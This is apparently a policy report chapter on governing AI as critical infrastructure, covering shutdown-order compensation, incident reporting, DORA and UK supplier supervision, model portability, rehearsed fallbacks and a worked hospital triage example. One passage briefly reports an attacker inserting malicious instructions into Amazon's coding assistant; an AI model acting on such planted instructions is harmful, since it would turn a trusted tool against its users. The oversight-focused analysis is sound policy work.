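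The hospitals would have trouble recovering their money. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability and excuse failures that a government order causes. The AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have often refused it for emergency measures that protect the public. A hospital that had only lost access to a supplier's service would have a weak claim. Some of the harm would not be financial, because patients would wait longer for an answer.

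A utility can more easily pass the cost on to its customers. If it lost the model that forecasts demand, it could return to an older method and keep more power stations ready in case the forecast was wrong. An American utility with regulated prices can usually ask its state commission to let it recover reasonable costs through customers' bills.

Some organisations would get no warning. The bill would require the provider to tell each operator or user about an order "to the extent practicable", but the provider may never have heard of a hospital that uses the model through another company's software.

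Public compensation would spread the cost more fairly, but covering every loss would give hospitals less reason to pay for a fallback. Without compensation, every hospital that depends on the model has a reason to fight the order, as more than a hundred technology executives did in June.

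## Which lessons of infrastructure governance transfer to AI

A shutdown order is a last resort. On electricity grids and telephone networks, faults stay small mostly because of earlier measures: outage reports, enforceable rules, spare capacity and practice at restoring service. Researchers and legislators now propose similar tools for AI, but some of these tools rely on features of wires and switches that models lack.

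### How AI differs from older utilities

Electricity is the same whether it comes from a dam or a wind farm, so a grid operator can replace one power station with another without customers having to test their appliances. A customer who replaces one AI model with another gets different answers and has to check them. This makes AI harder to correct, and it is probably the most important difference between AI and other infrastructure, because so much of infrastructure policy consists of arranging for one supply to take over from another.

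AI models change every few months, while a large power transformer can stay in service for decades. Frequent change makes correction easier in one way, because customers get practice at switching and have less time to build around any one version. But it also means that test results and rules written for a particular kind of model go out of date quickly.

Because software is easy to copy, a company can keep an old model, or run a new one on the same requests and compare the answers before anyone relies on the new ones. A utility could not build a second power grid for testing. But easy copying also means that copies of an open-weight model can end up on machines that nobody has listed.

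A provider that hosts its model can repair it for every customer who hasn't pinned an older version. AT&T had the same central control over its 114 switches in 1990, which let it repair them all but had also let it install faulty software on all of them.

AI agents have no close equivalent among older utilities. An agent reads its own earlier notes, changes files or places orders, and starts its next step from the result. If it has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one in a 50-step task. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel orders it has already placed, so somebody still has to find and undo them. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe a related danger in AI that helps run physical infrastructure. Such systems can handle the kinds of uncertainty they met in training, but they struggle with cascading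 failures that go beyond it. Sharma and Pursiainen propose limiting how far the AI can act alone, with four modes of human oversight matched to the complexity of the task and the severity of a failure.

### Incident reports

The FCC made telephone companies report outages because nobody knew how common they were. Such a rule works only if reportable events are clearly defined and somebody notices them. AI service outages meet these conditions, but silent faults often have no clear definition and go unnoticed.

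Some reporting duties for AI already exist. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of leading models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Anthropic's misrouted requests of August 2025 would probably not have met either definition. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, noted that infrastructure operators had channels for reporting cyber incidents but none for AI incidents, and that someone would first have to define an AI incident.

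European banks have a broader duty under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance. They must report any major technology failure, whatever its cause, though they can report only the failures they detect. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual report based on these notices, which found that technology risk is highly interconnected and international.

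A reporting threshold copied from telephones would also miss failures that cause no downtime. Suppose a model stays online and answers 100 million requests a day, but 0.8% go to the wrong servers and half of those get wrong answers as a result. That is 400,000 errors a day. A rule that required a report after a million such errors would apply on the third day. But the provider would have to know about the errors, and if the reporting deadline runs only from when it discovers them, it has an incentive not to look.

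Regulators could instead require providers to run a fixed set of test questions through their live service every day and report any fall in the score. Detecting a fault of this size takes more than 60,000 questions, as the earlier example of misrouted requests showed. That is a lot for a customer to run, but only about 0.06% of this provider's daily traffic. No regulator appears to have tried this. The questions would have to stay secret, and the test would miss faults in the deployer's own software.

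### Enforceable reliability standards

Grid standards addressed a different problem, since each utility bore only part of the damage its neglect caused. A regulator can enforce a standard only if it can measure compliance. Availability is easy to measure, and a provider that promised 99.9% could be down for about 43 minutes a month. Answer quality is much harder to measure, because a model that is excellent at summarising contracts may be poor at spotting a heart attack, and no single number covers both.

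The EU sets requirements for how a model is used as well as for the model itself. Providers of high-risk systems will have to declare how accurate their systems are, but that duty, like most of the others, doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical details.

The N-1 criterion transfers to AI better than any measure of quality. It requires a power grid to survive the loss of any one line, without specifying what the line should be made of. A regulator could similarly require an emergency service to keep working after losing any one model, and check this by observing a test. This would prepare the service for a model's sudden withdrawal or outage, but it wouldn't reveal that a running model had started to give bad answers.

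### Supervision of critical suppliers

A bank can inspect its own systems but has little power over a cloud company that serves thousands of other customers. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial regulators some authority over these suppliers. Neither has yet used it on a company whose main business is making AI models.

| | EU, under DORA | Britain's critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
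| Rules took effect | 17 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |
| First suppliers designated | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Suppliers covered | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Four: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| What supervisors can do | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes | Require scenario tests, incident reports and self-assessments |
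| Prospects for AI developers | Officials expect to designate some, with no timetable | MPs have asked for it |

Marc Andries, who helps direct the EU's oversight, says AI companies have expressed interest in joining it, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They can apply, since suppliers may volunteer to be designated as critical, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. It also puts the supervisory staff at about 30 people, which is few for 19 very large companies.

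The regime needs to identify the right suppliers to work. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the European authorities start from the banks' registers. The registers can miss the provider of a widely used model. Suppose 100 banks buy customer-service software from 20 companies, and all 20 products use the same model. If the banks don't class customer service as critical, the registers list each software company five times on average but omit the model's provider.

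The powers are also limited. Supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but otherwise they mostly make recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies, even with some of their EU subsidiaries on the list. As a last resort, though, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of a critical supplier. This may be the most direct power of correction in DORA, but it would be risky to use if the banks had no fallback.

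Britain has moved more slowly. Its rules date from January 2025 (Katten's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*), and the Treasury announced the first four suppliers 18 months later (the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). In July the committee welcomed the four but added that specific AI firms might need designating as their use expanded (Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026)). HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) allows about six months for each case, so a recommendation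 made this month would normally lead to a decision in June 2027. The designation attaches to the company, so it would still apply even though the provider might release two new generations of its model in that time.

The British duties would suit AI providers fairly well. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, from Compare the Cloud, lists scenario tests, self-assessments, and incident reports to affected firms as well as regulators. The reporting duty would require an AI provider to warn its customers about a silent fault once it had found one, which is now voluntary. Under both regimes, banks keep all their existing responsibilities, and neither regime covers hospitals or benefit offices.

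### Making it possible to leave

Number portability and interconnection made it easier to leave a telephone company, but both depended on calls being much the same whichever company carried them.

Connecting a replacement AI model is the easy part of switching, since most models accept text through similar interfaces. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to help customers move their data elsewhere. But a customer can't transfer a model's behaviour to a competitor. If it fine-tuned a closed model, it can take its training examples, but the provider keeps the weights, so the customer has to fine-tune the new model from scratch. Portability rules can therefore make a replacement easier to connect but not much easier to test.

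A right of access would protect customers from suddenly losing a model for commercial reasons. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from Claude after reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, might buy Windsurf. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* cites this as a reason for rules on access. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report published at Vanderbilt University, recommends a neutrality requirement for models that companies sell to other businesses, similar to the one once imposed on internet providers. Such a rule would need a clear exception for safety, or a provider that cut off a dangerous application could be sued for discrimination.

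*Multiple suppliers* protect a deployer if one fails or refuses to supply it. This works if the second supplier has spare capacity, runs on separate machines and doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The last condition often fails because suppliers' errors are correlated. The Pentagon now has models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes it less dependent on any one company, but it may have to test every change to a workflow three times.

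*Notice* before retirement gives customers time to find a replacement if it reaches them and is long enough. OpenAI gave organisations nine weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from their Custom GPTs. If a company uses a model in 12 products and its one testing team needs two weeks for each, testing them all takes 24 weeks, and the team can finish only four in nine weeks. A fixed notice period therefore suits light users better than heavy ones. LIBOR's users had more than four years' notice, but some contracts still needed an act of Congress to replace the rate.

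*Preserved old versions* are AI's clearest advantage over older infrastructure. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes if each weight needs two bytes, so storing it would cost $50 a month at $25 a terabyte. Keeping it ready to answer requests costs far more, about $35,000 a month if it takes 16 chips at $3 an hour each, even with no customers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Stored weights make a later revival possible, but they don't give a customer whose product has just broken a working version to switch to immediately. A sensible rule might require providers to keep the previous version running for some months and then only store it, with exceptions for versions that have a dangerous flaw.

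### Rehearsed fallbacks

Grid operators plan for a black start because a power station that has never started without outside power may fail to do so in an emergency. The usual fire-safety code similarly requires American hospitals to run their emergency generators under load for at least 30 minutes every month and for four hours every three years.

Similar drills are possible with AI. They need a substitute for the AI, staff who can use the substitute, and managers willing to accept a morning of slower work. The managers' agreement may be the hardest to get. DORA requires banks to test their exit plans for critical functions, although the registers record only whether a plan exists. British banks must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they can stay within it. Neither rule was written for AI, which is an advantage because both apply whatever kind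 of model a bank uses, even if its managers don't know it uses one.

### The Carnegie agenda

*Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026, applies this kind of thinking to AI in American critical infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues adapt established ways of reducing the risks of new technology into an agenda for companies and for federal and state governments. Their main precedent is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. An AI failure at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, but at an electricity or water company it could cut off the supply.

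Besides the growing difficulty of changing course, they give two reasons to act now. Staff who could have stepped in will leave, and money from the investment boom can pay for precautions today but might not be available later. Kolasky, one of the three, had made a more specific proposal in a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on.

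Arthur's model supports acting early, since a small subsidy changed the outcome only before one technology had pulled ahead. Collingridge's dilemma counts against acting early, because nobody yet knows which harms to prevent. This is less of a problem for precautions that don't require a forecast. An operator can list the models it uses and practise working without them before anyone knows which will fail, whereas a detailed standard for grid-control AI written this year could easily be wrong.

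Precautions cost money, and some American politicians fear that they would slow the country in its competition with China. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) replies that countries also compete for net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles failures well could benefit more overall even if it adopts AI slightly more slowly. This argument is plausible over decades, but it is less persuasive to a company that has to match a competitor's price this year.

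### Whether to call AI critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. In August 2026 a campaign group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the president to add AI as a sector. The group's definition of the sector includes models, data centres and specialised chips.

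Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* applies four tests from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency: whether AI is a coherent sector, whether disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether coordination would help. It stresses that a few companies make the models that other sectors depend on, so one flaw can spread widely. In July 2025, for example, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error.

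CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains that designation gives access to federal help, often free, including incident response and threat intelligence. The sector would also get a lead agency, and Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop he expected a turf war over which one. He also pointed to a quicker route, ANCHOR-CI, a programme launched in July that lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will be designated eventually, but warned that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

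*Critical Risks*, an early 2024 brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, raised the more basic objection that nearly anything can already count as critical infrastructure, and that a policy with such vague boundaries is unfit for regulating AI. The GAO has since found gaps in the government's first assessments of AI risks in the existing sectors, including in how agencies identified the risks and judged their severity, which gives the critics some support.

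CISA has since begun to shift its focus from broad sectors to the particular assets whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. This approach is easier to apply to a data centre than to a model. In ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026), one security executive said that data centres were already critical infrastructure in practice, whatever the policy.

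Designating AI as critical infrastructure would help most with mapping dependencies and defending against attacks, and much less with models that are simply wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that it is hard to tell from a model's output that the model is getting worse, and a programme for keeping AI running has no obvious way to decide that a model should be stopped.

### Utility-style regulation

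Utility regulation goes further than designation by setting the terms on which a company does business. A public utility usually has to serve everyone on fair terms and often needs approval for its prices. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for borrowing from this tradition because several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The tools include structural separation, which stops a company that controls one layer from competing in the next, and rules against discriminating between customers. Governments could also provide their own computing or models.

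*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier brief by Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), linked concentration to resilience as well as to prices and innovation. Concentration also affects correctability, because a customer with alternatives can leave a provider that is slow to repair its model. Utility regulation, unlike competition, provides a way to pay for spare capacity. A regulated electricity company can charge its customers for reserve power stations that stand idle most of the year, but an AI company that keeps chips in reserve for its competitors' customers has no one to charge for them.

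*Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), an opinion piece in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes the comparison with electricity more directly. The comparison fits cloud computing better than it fits AI models. If Grogan is right that models are becoming interchangeable for many purposes, the case for regulating their makers as monopolies weakens, and the case for regulating the cloud companies they rely on strengthens. The legal scholar Cohen argues that generative models learn from an internet whose platforms were built to extract data and reward certain kinds of content, and that most approaches to governing AI pay little attention to this. A rule about fair access wouldn't improve what a model had learned.

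Large companies can also turn regulation to their advantage. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who observes that leading AI companies often write their own regulation. Compliance that costs $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 25% for one that earns $20 million. AI companies that have shown interest in joining DORA may be public-spirited, but supervision reassures banks in a way that a small competitor could not easily match.

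The usual reply is to regulate only companies that many others depend on. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, suggests judging AI infrastructure by dependence, lock-in and how easily users could replace it, as well as by the safety of each system. A threshold based on the first three criteria would spare most small companies, but it wouldn't stop large ones from helping to write the rules. Leaving the market alone may entrench incumbents too, since R Street's own article reports that business users complain of high switching costs.

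Regulation might also freeze designs that are still immature. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* points out that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not address the internet, which was just emerging and soon changed the industry the act had reorganised. AI is changing faster than telephone technology did. Regulators can reduce this risk by specifying results instead of methods. For example, a requirement that urgent patients get an answer within an hour, with or without the model, would still make sense as models change.

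The objection most relevant to correctability is that a government may hesitate to stop a service it has declared essential. American emergency law already tends to favor keeping electricity running, and the provider of a model declared essential could cite that status to oppose any order to stop it.

Governments can reduce this problem by declaring the work essential instead of the model. Hospital triage has to continue, for example, but it doesn't have to depend on any particular software. Such a law would require a hospital to keep triaging patients if its model stopped, but would not protect the model itself. It would work only if the hospital could triage patients without that model.

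### A hospital's triage model

Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 messages a day from patients, of which 60 are urgent. A model in a software company's product sends the messages it identifies as urgent to a nurse and the rest to the right clinic. It catches 54 of the 60 urgent messages. Sorting a message by hand takes five minutes, and staff time costs $60 an hour, so sorting all 2,000 by hand would cost $10,000 a day. These figures, and the costs and results below, are assumptions chosen to show how the precautions work together.

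The hospital starts with an *inventory entry*. A staff member records the product, the model and version inside it, the cloud it runs on, every program that uses its output, and who may switch it off. The entry takes two days to compile, mostly spent getting answers from the software company, and an hour a month to keep up to date. While compiling it, the hospital learns that its bed-planning software reads the model's urgency scores, which nobody on the triage team knew.

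The next step is a *degraded mode*, a reduced service that keeps the most important work going. If the model stops, nurses read the messages that a simple keyword search picks out for symptoms such as chest pain, plus everything from patients who are pregnant, having chemotherapy or just home from surgery. Together these come to 500 messages a day, which cost $2,500 to sort and include 48 of the 60 urgent ones. The other 1,500 wait, and their senders get an automatic reply with a phone number to call. The hospital could manage this way for a day or two, but after a week it would have a backlog of more than 10,000 messages.

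Twice a year the hospital runs a drill in which it disconnects the model for four hours on a weekday morning. In that time, 800 messages arrive. One team uses the degraded mode, and a second reads all the remaining messages so that no patient is harmed. In the first drill, the hospital learns that two nurses have no login for the message system and that the bed-planning software treats a missing score as "not urgent".

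The drill can also expose a silent fault. Afterwards, staff run the 800 messages through the model and compare its decisions with the nurses'. About 24 of the messages should be urgent, and a model working normally would miss two or three of them. A fault that tripled the error rate would raise that to about seven. If the hospital investigated whenever the model missed six or more, it would catch a fault of that size 77% of the time and investigate needlessly after about 3% of drills. But a fault that began the day after a drill could still last six months.

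The *replacement test* uses 1,000 old messages, 300 of them urgent, that two nurses have each read and labelled. Before accepting a new version of the model, the hospital runs the messages through both versions. Say the old version catches 270 of the urgent messages and the new one catches 276. The new version catches 18 that the old one missed, but it misses 12 that the old one caught, and nine of those 12 came from pregnant patients. Suppose the set has 30 urgent messages from pregnant patients, and the number caught has fallen from 27 to 18. The hospital can refuse the update, or have a nurse read every message from a pregnant patient until the software company has fixed the problem.

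| Precaution | Cost in the first year | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | $1,700 | Other software that uses the scores; retirement notices that would have gone to the wrong person | Worse answers; changes the supplier doesn't disclose |
| Degraded mode | $4,800 to prepare, then $2,500 for each day of use | Most urgent messages during a stop | 12 urgent messages a day |
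| Two drills | $8,000 | Missing logins, untrained staff, bad reactions to missing scores, large silent faults | Small faults, and any fault between drills |
| Replacement test, used twice | $12,000 | Groups of patients for whom the new model is worse | Kinds of message not in the test set; faults in the provider's live service |

The total is $26,500, a little less than the cost of sorting every message by hand for three days. A large hospital could afford that for one model but perhaps not for 50, so it would have to decide which models patients' lives depend on. If it could pay for only one precaution, the drill would probably be the best choice, because staff can't run one without first working out what they would do instead and finding out what else stops when the model does.
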